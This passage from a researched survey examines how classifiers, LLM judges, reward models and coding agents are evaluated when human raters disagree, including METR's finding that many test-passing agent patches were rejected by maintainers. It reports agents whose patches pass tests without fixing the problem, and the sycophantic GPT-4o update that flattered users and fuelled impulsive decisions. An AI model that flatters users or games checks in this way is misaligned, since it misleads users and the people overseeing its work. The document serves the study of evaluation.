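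Even the .68 is probably too high, because Kumar and colleagues tested each person's threshold on the same ratings, typically 20, that they had used to fit it. They also gave people who wanted nothing hidden the highest possible threshold, which made those people very easy to satisfy. The study therefore gives little evidence that personal thresholds work better than a well-chosen common one.

A threshold also can't change the order in which Perspective ranks comments. The friendly message "holy shit, you are perfect!" scored .83, though all its annotators found it harmless. Most of the comments that Perspective overrated by the widest margins were profanity, and the most common kind it underrated were attacks on minorities, women and LGBTQ+ people. A reader who wants attacks hidden but doesn't mind swearing needs a different model. For 21.6% of annotators, the threshold that maximised F1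 was zero, which hides every comment.

Thresholds for demographic groups helped less than personal ones. Grouping by age helped most, raising accuracy to at most .44, and a separate threshold for LGBTQ+ annotators didn't raise it at all. This fits the finding by Orlikowski and colleagues that information about individuals predicts ratings much better than information about their groups.

### Costs for individual items

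People also mind some errors more than others of the same type. Papenmeier and colleagues showed 225 people the output of invented classifiers that sorted shoppers' sentences by whether they described a laptop or a jacket. A sentence asking for pockets and a hood was easy, while one asking for something new and cheap was impossible to classify because it could have described either. Three of the classifiers were right 73% of the time and differed only in which sentences they got wrong. Participants judged accuracy lowest when the mistakes were on easy sentences and highest when they were on impossible ones.

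Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, propose a metric that reflects this, called *normalized excess cost* (NEC). It works as follows:

1. Give each comment a cost equal to the size, ignoring the sign, of ln((toxic votes + 1) / (non-toxic votes + 1)). Adding 1 to each count keeps the cost finite when the vote is unanimous.
2. Add up the costs of the comments on which the filter contradicts the majority.
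3. Divide by the total cost of all the comments.

With ten annotators, a mistake on a unanimous comment costs ln 11, or 2.40. On a six-to-four comment it costs ln(7 / 5), or .34, about a seventh as much. If every comment had the same cost, NEC would equal the ordinary error rate. For the three comments from the theory section, with ten votes each, the results are:

| The filter's only mistake | Cost of that comment | Error rate | NEC |
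|---|---|---|---|
| Removes A (1 toxic vote) | 1.61 | 33.3% | 53% |
| Removes B (4 toxic votes) | .34 | 33.3% | 11% |
| Keeps C (8 toxic votes) | 1.10 | 33.3% | 36% |

Kang and Mussmann also tried using the majority's margin of victory as the cost, which makes NEC a rescaled version of agreement with individual annotators. Agreement on these three comments can range from 23.3% to 76.7%. The filter that wrongly removes B reaches 70%, one-eighth of the way down from the top of that range, so its NEC under this version is 12.5%.

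On Jigsaw's data, a simple classifier based on word frequencies had an error rate of 5.3% and an NEC of 1.8%, so its mistakes were mostly on comments that annotators had disagreed about. The gap was proportionally smaller on other tasks. The error rate was 6.7% and the NEC 4.2% for detecting injuries in photographs of turkeys, and 21.7% and 14.8% for predicting high blood pressure, with errors weighted by distance from the diagnostic cut-off.

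The new metric changes the size of scores more than the ranking of systems. NEC had a rank correlation of about .95 to .98 with the error rate, so a developer would usually choose the same system with either metric. Training with these costs did not consistently improve results on real data. The score also depends on the cost formula, and one alternative halved the Jigsaw figure to .9%.

An NEC of 1.8% doesn't mean only 1.8% of people would object. The majority oracle has an NEC of zero on the three comments, although it contradicts 23.3% of the annotators' answers. NEC also gives a wrong removal and a missed insult the same weight when the votes are equally lopsided, though a developer could triple the weight of one of them.

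The most doubtful assumption is that disagreement makes an error less important. This seems reasonable for a sentence that could describe either a laptop or a jacket. But a coded insult that only its targets recognise will also split a panel, and missing it could do more harm than missing an obvious one. Kang and Mussmann warn that developers could use "low-cost" errors to excuse poor performance for marginalised groups. They recommend using diverse panels and checking whether panels disagree most about content concerning particular groups.

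### Audits led by users

A survey can measure only the errors that its designers thought to include. In *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues let users look for errors themselves with a tool called IndieLabel. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes how it works. The auditor rates about 20 comments, including extra ones near the line between toxic and harmless. In about 30 seconds, the tool uses earlier annotators' individual labels to train a model that predicts how the auditor would rate a much larger set. The auditor then picks a topic, sees where Perspective's ratings differ from the predicted ones, and selects examples for a report to the developer.

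Seventeen people without technical training tried it. They found problems that experts had already documented, and others that had received less attention, such as missing veiled hate and wrongly flagging reclaimed slurs. They sometimes disagreed with each other. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when the writer used it as an insult, while others wanted it banned altogether.

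Auditors can discard an example if the tool has misjudged their opinion, but if the tool wrongly predicts that they would agree with Perspective, they may never see the error. An audit is therefore better at finding kinds of error than at estimating how common they are. *MonitrLLM* (2026) extends the idea to language models by collecting people's real conversations, along with what they were trying to do and whether they thought it had worked.

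### Stated and actual acceptance

People may not react to a real system as they expect to. Kay and colleagues tested this with 22 people in Seattle, using a year of records on how well weather services had predicted rain. Participants rated the services they already used, then rated one of them again at various hypothetical levels of accuracy. They rated the real services higher than hypothetical ones of the same accuracy, and accuracy affected their ratings of the real services less. A model that corrected for these differences predicted the real ratings with an average error of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Always guessing the middle rating would have been off by 1.09, so the survey improved the predictions only a little.

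The ratings were probably higher partly because people had already dropped the services they couldn't stand. Users of a comment filter often can't drop it, so a survey might not underestimate their acceptance in the same way.

Larger experiments have since recorded behaviour, but it is hard to tell from behaviour whether people accept a filter's errors. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. Filtering changed what users saw but not what they did. They may have approved of the filter, failed to notice it or disliked it too little to act. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), which combines a survey with logs from a large field experiment, treats sharing as a sign of what users prefer. But someone who shares toxic posts may still want a site to remove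 those that target their friends. Researchers could test acceptance better by asking people which errors they would accept, assigning them at random to filters that make those errors, and recording who appeals, changes the settings or leaves.

### Respondents and the people affected

The people who answer surveys often aren't the people the errors harm. Lammerts and colleagues asked respondents to imagine reading SocialNet, not having their own post wrongly demoted or being insulted in someone else's. They also acknowledge that the values from their survey leave out much of the harm to moderators who have to read hate speech. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, only 29% of annotators said they had been targets of toxic content. Recruiting more people from each demographic group, as the DICES project did, makes a panel more diverse but doesn't ensure that it includes the people a particular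 filter affects.

Averaging can hide the problem even when those people do take part. Suppose 95% of a site's users think a wrong removal is three times as bad as a missed insult. The other 5%, who receive most of the insults, think a missed insult is ten times as bad as a wrong removal. If each group gives the lesser error a weight of 1, the average weight is 2.9 for a wrong removal and 1.45 for a missed insult. The site would therefore choose the lenient filter from the start of this section. Using only the 5%'s weights, the weighted errors total 310 for that filter and 130 for the strict one.

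## Experiments on replacing human annotators with automated judges

Surveying people takes too long to repeat every time a developer changes a system. Many developers therefore use a language model as an automated judge instead. A judge can quickly rate thousands of comments for toxicity or thousands of chatbot replies for helpfulness. Its ratings are useful only if they resemble the ones people would have given, so developers usually validate it first:

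1. Several people rate each item in a small sample.
2. The developers combine these ratings into one aggregated label per item.
3. The judge rates the same items.
4. The developers report how often the judge matches the aggregated labels, as a percentage or a kappa.

Step 2 hides minority views here, just as it does when developers test a filter. Keeping the individual labels solves only part of the problem. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) that annotators often have to pick one answer when they consider several reasonable. Developers who rely on the resulting ratings can choose the wrong judge.

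### Forced choices and response sets

A *forced-choice* question makes annotators pick one answer, while a *response-set* question lets them tick every answer they consider reasonable. Someone who reads "Nice work, genius" without knowing whether the writer and the recipient are friends might tick both "toxic" and "not toxic". A forced-choice question would hide that they considered both answers reasonable.

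Suppose 30% of annotators accept only "toxic" for a comment, 30% accept only "not toxic", and 40% accept either. If they must all choose one label, the result depends on which label the last group picks.

| How the 40% who accept either answer respond | Recorded as "toxic" | Recorded as "not toxic" | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not toxic" | 30% | 70% | Not toxic |
| "Toxic" a quarter of the time | 40% | 60% | Not toxic |
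| "Toxic" half the time | 50% | 50% | Tie |
| Always "toxic" | 70% | 30% | Toxic |

The majority label reverses between the rows even though no annotator's view of the comment changes. The response sets are the same in every row, with 70% of annotators considering "toxic" reasonable and 70% considering "not toxic" reasonable. These shares add up to more than 100% because 40% of annotators consider both labels reasonable.

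Forced choices can therefore exaggerate how many people a decision would upset. In the first row, the labels suggest that removing the comment would go against 70% of annotators, but only 30% would actually object, the same share that would object to keeping it.

### How views turn into ratings

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), breaks recorded ratings down into three parts:

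- **Real views:** the response set each annotator would consistently give when paying attention.
- **Slips:** the chance that an annotator ticks a different set by mistake.
- **Forced-choice habits:** the chance that an annotator picks each answer from their set when only one is allowed.

If *θ* lists the share of annotators with each response set, *E* is a table of slip probabilities and *F* is a table of forced-choice probabilities, the recorded label shares are

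*O* = *F* × *E* × *θ*

In the example, *θ* is 30% "toxic" only, 30% "not toxic" only and 40% both. Suppose annotators tick the wrong set 10% of the time, with the two wrong sets equally likely. The observed shares are then 30.5%, 30.5% and 39%. If people who ticked both pick "toxic" a quarter of the time when they must choose one label, the recorded share of "toxic" is 30.5% + .25 × 39%, or 40.25%. Without slips it would have been 40%. The slips nearly cancel out here, though they would matter more if most of them went in one direction. The way people choose when they accept both labels can move the share by 40 points.

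More forced-choice data won't reveal raters' real views, even if raters make no mistakes. With two answers, the recorded shares provide only one independent number, while the three response sets (either answer alone, or both) have two unknown shares. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, developers can recover the views from forced choices only if the task offers a separate answer for every response set. A toxicity task would need a third option, such as "maybe", with an instruction to choose it whenever both other answers are reasonable.

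The disagreement deconvolution can't separate these parts either, because its flip rate combines slips with the wavering of people who accept both answers.

### How a worse judge can look better

An automated judge also has tendencies when it must choose between two acceptable labels, and they may differ from people's. Suppose the annotators in the example always answer "not toxic" when they find both labels acceptable. A developer runs two judges on the comment many times, asking each judge both kinds of question.

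| | Only "toxic" | Only "not toxic" | Either | Forced choice: "toxic" | Considers "toxic" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| Judge A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Judge B | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

Judge A's response sets (the labels it considers acceptable) match the annotators' exactly, but when it accepts both "toxic" and "not toxic" and must choose one, it picks "toxic". Judge B never accepts both labels. The usual validation compares a judge's forced choices with the annotators' majority vote, so it favours B, whose most common forced choice is "not toxic", like the annotators'. Using label shares instead of the majority vote still favours B, because its shares also match the annotators' exactly.

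Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing how often people and the judge consider each answer reasonable, then adding up the squared differences. Judge A scores a perfect 0. Judge B scores (0.7 − 0.3)², or 0.16, for "toxic" and 0 for "not toxic".

The experiments tested several agreement measures by using each to choose a judge, then checking how well that judge would perform in use. In one test, content filtering, a site removes a comment if at least a set share of people consider "toxic" a reasonable label for it, and the judge is scored on how often it leads to the same decision as the annotators. At a 50% threshold, the site would remove the comment based on ratings from the annotators or judge A, but keep it based on judge B's. In the other test, the judge is used to estimate how many of a system's outputs are toxic.

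This filtering rule is based on only one of the two answers. In the example, 70% of people would also accept keeping the comment, so judge B's decision would upset no more people than judge A's. If the site removed comments only when fewer than half of people considered "not toxic" reasonable, both judges would correctly keep this one. Judge A still describes people's views better, but how much that matters depends on the site's policy.

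### Simulated and real judges

Guerdan and colleagues simulated 50 judges rating 100 items. They varied whether people and judges leaned towards or away from the label of interest when they found several labels acceptable. If both leaned the same way, or if the task had an option for every combination of acceptable labels, the judges selected using each agreement measure were of similar quality. If they leaned in opposite directions, the judges selected using measures based on majority labels were often poor. These measures could also give the same top score to several judges whose filtering decisions differed in quality.

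Slips affected the choice of judge less than forced-choice habits did, even when 30% of people's response sets contained an error. This is partly because the simulation added slips only to people's responses. All the judges were compared with the same distorted responses, so their ranking changed little. The simulation counted none of the variation in a judge's answers as error. But *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that automated judges give inconsistent scores when they rate the same item repeatedly, so real judges may also make something like slips.

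The experiments on real tasks tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. One task was judging toxicity in Civil Comments, and three were versions of entailment. The other seven involved rating summaries or chatbot replies for qualities such as relevance, fluency and factual accuracy. Every task except Civil Comments had between three and 100 existing human ratings per item. The judges answered both forced-choice and response-set questions.

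Guerdan and colleagues found that the judge chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than the one chosen using response sets.

The researchers also simulated the human response sets, because the datasets contained only forced choices. They assumed that a fraction *β* of the people who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. For example, if 30% of annotators called a comment toxic and *β* is .3, the share who consider "toxic" reasonable is .3 + .3 × .7, or 51%, which is just enough to cross a 50% threshold and reverse the decision.

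The best judge can therefore depend on *β*, which has not been measured. In an early test with five judges on Civil Comments, choosing by agreement with the majority label always selected Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was the right choice when *β* was .2 or less. At .3 and .4, Mistral Small's decisions matched people's better. The sample consisted of contested comments, where more people probably accept both answers than in ordinary traffic. The experiments show that the usual method can go badly wrong, but they don't establish how often it does.

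### What better validation would cost

The remedy that takes the least effort is to add a "maybe" option with clear instructions for using it. In the simulations, using one rating per item with this option led to the selection of as good a judge as using three ratings per item without it. Another remedy is to ask response-set questions, which require no more calls to a judge than forced-choice questions, though asking both doubles the number of calls.

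How much effort human annotators need to select every answer that applies depends on the task. Ticking both "toxic" and "not toxic" may be easier than choosing between them. But a five-point scale has 31 possible response sets, and considering each point separately takes more effort. With only eight ratings per item, Guerdan and colleagues couldn't reliably estimate the share of ratings for each set, so they reduced the five-point scales to two answers.

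Developers also need several people to rate each item. In the simulations, every measure led to poor choices when there were one to three ratings per item. Even without an automated judge, filtering decisions based on a single rating differed from the whole pool's decision on 30% of items.

A team that already has a large forced-choice dataset can ask people both forced-choice and response-set questions about a small sample, then use those answers to estimate response sets for the rest instead of collecting the whole dataset again. Guerdan and colleagues tried this with 200 simulated pairs of answers and found that it worked well.

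However, they assumed that the same conversion rates apply to every item, which could cause problems. In the 30/30/40 example, 70 of every 100 annotators answered "not toxic", and 40 of those 70 (57%) would also accept "toxic". Applying that rate to a remark about the weather that everyone called "not toxic" would imply that 57% of people consider "toxic" a reasonable label. A site with a 50% threshold would then remove the remark. Using separate rates for clear and contested comments would reduce this problem, much as the bands in the disagreement deconvolution do for flip rates, but it would require more pairs.

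### Divided preferences

The same problem arises in training chat assistants. People compare two replies, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer. Developers then train the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model doesn't account for disagreement among people, the assistant learns to suit only some of its users.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets of such comparisons. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators preferred different replies in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference.

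Many of these disagreements were matters of taste. In one, the request was for advice on whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two replies were 356 and 53 words long. The table shows how often some of the causes contributed to disagreement in small samples. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
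| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Artistic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

The usual kind of reward model, called Bradley-Terry, gives each reply a score *r* and calculates the probability that someone prefers reply A as

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

If three out of four people prefer A, the scores should differ by ln 3, or 1.10, which gives a 75% probability that a person prefers A. If people split evenly, the scores should be equal. But developers usually train on the majority's choice, which pushes the 75% towards 100%.

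Zhang and colleagues found that reward models scored two replies almost as far apart when annotators disagreed about which was better as when they agreed. One model trained on HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings put the replies 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a preference, 0.86 apart when most of them called the pair a tie, and 1.22 apart when their preferences diverged. The last gap is about halfway between the other two, so this model did respond somewhat to disagreement. But the gap grew to 1.34 when annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, even though picking a winner is hardest to justify for those pairs.

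Training on every annotator's answer made the models less confident overall. On MultiPref, the average probability they assigned to the preferred reply fell from .79 to .67 on pairs with clear agreement and from .66 to .58 on pairs that annotators agreed were ties. According to Zhang and colleagues, the models still failed to distinguish pairs that divided annotators from pairs they agreed on.

A single score can't fully represent disagreement. If half the annotators give a reply 5 out of 5 and the other half give it 1, its average is 3, the same as a reply that everyone gives a 3. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict both the average rating and the spread. These models were better at distinguishing pairs of replies that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, raising the ROC AUC by 0.16.

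Automated judges also consistently picked a winner when people were split. This can penalise cautious assistants. Suppose one assistant responds to an ambiguous request by asking what the user meant, and another guesses. If users are evenly split between the two approaches, a judge that always favours guessing will make the first assistant look worse than it is. The same can happen when an assistant refuses an unsafe request.

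Zhang and colleagues propose finding such comparisons and removing them from tests that use automated judges. Reporting results on those comparisons separately would be better, for the same reason that developers shouldn't drop disputed items from a test set. The reward models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

### Is a judge as good as another annotator?

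The methods above help a developer choose between judges, but the best one may still be worse than a person. A score such as the .709 of HealthBench's judge doesn't settle this. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that gives a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items, and works as follows:

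1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the judge and the share who agree with the person left out.
3. Find how often the judge does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Subtract an allowance *ε* from the person's figure, because people cost more than a judge. Test whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the result.
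5. Repeat for each annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose two annotators call a comment toxic, a third calls it harmless, and the judge calls it toxic. The judge beats the third annotator, because it agrees with both of the others and the third annotator agrees with neither. The judge ties with each of the first two, because the judge and that annotator each agree with one of the two remaining annotators.

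Whether the judge wins can depend on the size of the allowance. Suppose the judge does better than one annotator on 15 of 100 items, does worse on 20 and ties on 65. The judge then does at least as well as the annotator on 80% of items, and the annotator does at least as well as the judge on 85%. With an allowance of .2, the judge wins significantly (*p* < .01), even though it did worse more often than better. With an allowance of .1, it doesn't (*p* = .2). Developers should therefore fix the allowance before they see the results.

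Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets with 3 to 13 annotators each, using six language models and four ways of prompting them. On nine datasets, at least one model passed with at least one kind of prompt. This doesn't show that a typical judge would pass, because trying up to 24 combinations gives many chances of success. A developer who picks the best combination should test it again on new items.

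To compare judges, they recommend averaging each judge's figure from step 3 over all annotators. With three annotators, the number of annotators a judge beats can take only four values, so two judges often tie. The average can separate them, and it also reflects how large the wins were.

### What the test can miss

Because ties count for both sides, a useless judge can pass when one label is rare. Suppose three annotators agree on all of 100 comments, calling 95 harmless and five toxic. A judge that calls everything harmless ties with each annotator on 95 comments and loses on five. It therefore does at least as well as each annotator on 95% of comments, while each annotator does at least as well as the judge on 100%. With an allowance of 0.1, the judge counts as beating all three annotators, even though it found none of the toxic comments. Calderon and colleagues offer a variant for unbalanced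 labels, which a comment filter would need.

The test also favours judges that agree with the majority. A judge that matched the majority oracle could never lose to an annotator on any item, so it would pass easily if there were enough items and the developer included some allowance for cost.

This may be fine if the dissenters are careless. But suppose four annotators label a comment containing a reclaimed slur toxic, and a fifth, the only one from the group that uses the slur, labels it harmless. A judge that labels it toxic agrees with all four, while the fifth annotator agrees with none of them, so the test ranks the judge above the person who best understands the comment. Calderon and colleagues propose another variant that takes more account of minority opinions in subjective tasks. A developer could also use response sets, giving the judge credit whenever the remaining annotators consider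 its answer reasonable.

Another practical obstacle is the need for a shared set of annotators, since large datasets often spread their items over thousands of people. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a sample of items and a few human labels for each, then replaces one of the labels with the judge's. The judge passes if agreement among the labels is not meaningfully lower with its label included than with human labels alone. About 100 items were often enough. Language models passed about half of the tests on real data, and the result depended mainly on the task.

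This version also rewards conformity. When a panel of three splits two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees. If a judge that follows the majority replaces a random member, it has a one-in-three chance of replacing the dissenter, which makes all three pairs agree. Otherwise the split stays the same. Average agreement rises from 33% to 56%, but only because the judge sometimes removes the minority view.

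## Observations of systems in use

Annotators and automated judges stand in for the people who must accept a system's output. In open-source software, researchers can ask those people directly, because each project's maintainers decide which proposed changes to accept. AI agents now write many of these changes. Developers usually score the agents with automated tests, whose results serve the same purpose as the aggregated label on a comment.

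### Patches that pass the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An agent reads the description of a problem and writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The agent succeeds if the patched code passes the tests for that problem.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared these scores with maintainers' decisions. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the problems. The patches came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude, all released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and didn't tell the maintainers which ones these were. The maintainers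 accepted each patch or requested changes, much as they would for an ordinary contribution.

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected. On average, the acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score, or 24.2 points after an adjustment for inconsistent reviewing. These two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 57.6% of the problems and had patches accepted for about 22.7%, so maintainers accepted about 39.4% of the patches that passed.

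### Dividing by 68%

METR adjusts the acceptance rates because maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged them all. It divides every rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%. This raises the average acceptance rate from 22.7% to 33.4%, which is 24.2 points below the average test score of 57.6%. The test scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

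Whether the division is right depends on why maintainers rejected the other 32%. The table applies three explanations to the AI patches that passed the tests.

| Why maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches | Share of test-passing AI patches that are really acceptable |
|---|---|
| They reject 32% of good patches by chance, but never accept a bad one | .394 / .68 = 58% |
| Chance reverses 32% of all their decisions | (.394 − .32) / (1 − .64) = 21% |
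| They are consistent, and those human patches fall short of their standards | 39% |

METR's calculation matches the first row. The second row uses the formula from the disagreement deconvolution, which makes the agents look worse because many of the accepted patches would have been accepted by chance. In the third row there is no noise to remove, so dividing by .68 hides how often both people and agents miss a real standard. The adjusted score then compares agents with past contributors, much as the discrepancy ratio compares a model with other experts.

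We can't tell from the study which row is closest. METR didn't report a test-retest check, which would help, and it gave the two scikit-learn maintainers different patches to review. There is some evidence that many of the rejections were over small matters. On average, maintainers judged the human patches to be about 90% of the way to acceptable. When METR counted any patch at least 80% of the way there as a success, about 85% of the human patches qualified, and the unadjusted gap between tests and maintainers was still 23.8 points. Noise in the final decision is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

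The 68% is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between 15 and 29 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The unadjusted figure may be more useful to a maintainer deciding whether to let agents submit patches, because someone has to deal with every rejected patch, whatever the reason.

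### Why maintainers said no

Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code was poor, for instance because it ignored the project's conventions. The first two are mostly failures of the tests, which should have caught the bug. Only the third resembles the disputes about toxicity, in which people apply different standards to something they all understand.

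The types of failure varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved quality, and GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models in that respect.

The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so the difference between them could reflect the projects' standards or just how strict each maintainer was.

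METR lists several other limits. It studied one benchmark and one way of running the agents. Maintainers had no automated checks to help them, and they might have recognised the human patches. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after the first review. However, METR told maintainers to overlook missing tests, which made acceptance easier. It suggests that better prompting might fix many of the quality problems, and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

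The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. It is unclear whether the gap between acceptance and test scores is widening. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that led the field at their release are included. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, expects rapid progress to close even large gaps like this quickly.

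Nobody seems to have repeated the study with newer models. The closest later work builds maintainers' standards into the scoring. For the benchmark in Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers defined what they would merge into their own projects. A patch that fails any "blocker" criterion scores zero, and other patches get a weighted score (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). On the harder version in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Pigott's *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) used similar blockers on 100 other tasks, and the same two models scored 67.3% and 63.7%, respectively.

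These are partial-credit scores, not acceptance rates, and Pigott deliberately chose tasks that are hard for current models. The scores show that the best models still often fall short of a demanding standard, but they don't show whether METR's gap has narrowed. To measure that, maintainers would have to review the new models' patches and human ones side by side, as they did for METR.

### Tests that reject good work

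Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark that the company had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final decision. Five software engineers also reviewed each task separately. The first review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

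Some of the faults make scores too low. A test may require a detail that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular way of implementing a feature, and so fail a patch that works. Other tests check too little and pass incomplete patches, which makes scores too high. The engineers found such low-coverage tests in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents found them in 4.1%, so most of the broken tasks had other faults.

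A model can pass a broken task. The best model on the benchmark had passed 80.3% of the tasks and failed 19.7%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, perhaps by guessing an unstated requirement or because the tests missed a fault in its patch.

The audit and METR's study were each better suited to finding a different kind of error. OpenAI's filter used traces of failed attempts, which can reveal tests that reject valid work. METR mostly reviewed patches that had passed, so it was better able to find tests that accept bad work. It also checked 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems, and found valid patches for only one problem. That sample wasn't random, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it, because about 42% of the agents' patches failed the tests and maintainers would have to accept more than four-fifths of those to close the unadjusted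 gap.

Maintainers' decisions aren't a perfect measure of quality either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 AI-written patches that were meant to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. Nine either brought no significant improvement or made the software slower. Previous merge rates and track records were also stronger predictors of acceptance than any group of patch features. A merge shows that a stakeholder accepted the work, which is what METR wanted to measure, but the stakeholder may not have checked that the patch works as described.

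### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In METR's study, people rejected work that had passed the metric. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had scored well on its metrics and with its trial users, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI gives its own account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update made the model GPT-4o *sycophantic*. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had evidence from three sources before the launch:

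- **Offline tests**, which score the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- **User trials**, in which a small share of users got the new version, also looked good. OpenAI judged these by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.
- **Expert testers**, who spend time talking to each new model, had doubts. Some said that its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

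OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' impressions. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company had seen that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI thinks several changes together caused the problem by weakening the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. These ratings carry useful information, but their weight can determine which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer .8 and a flattering one .6, while users' ratings give them .5 and .8. If users' ratings count for 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, .74 to .64. If they count for 50%, the flattering answer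 scores higher, .70 to .65, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

Collecting individual ratings instead of a majority vote wouldn't have prevented this, because most of the trial users apparently did like the new version. The problem was that the ratings recorded only users' first reactions. Someone may enjoy a reply that praises a bad plan and regret it after acting on the advice. A reply may also hurt people who never get to rate it, such as the target of anger it encouraged.

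OpenAI then changed its release rules. It can now block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality and tendency to deceive, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and user trials look good. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an early trial for volunteers and announce even small updates. It had acknowledged in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that one default personality can't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

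The new rules are sensible, but one episode is weak evidence for trusting testers over trials. OpenAI hasn't published how many testers had doubts, or how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. If they had vague doubts about half of all updates, a rule that let any doubt block a launch would stop many good ones. The company could check how well testers predict problems by recording each tester's verdict before every launch and comparing it with users' complaints a month later.

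### How Community Notes finds agreement

Contributors to Community Notes write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts on X. Other contributors rate each note as helpful or not, and X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have adopted or tried similar systems.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the original method when the programme had that name and X was still Twitter. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and the model predicts each rating as

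predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is how lenient this annotator is.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the annotator and the note. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.
- *i*ₙ is the note's own score, the part of its appeal that viewpoint and leniency don't explain.

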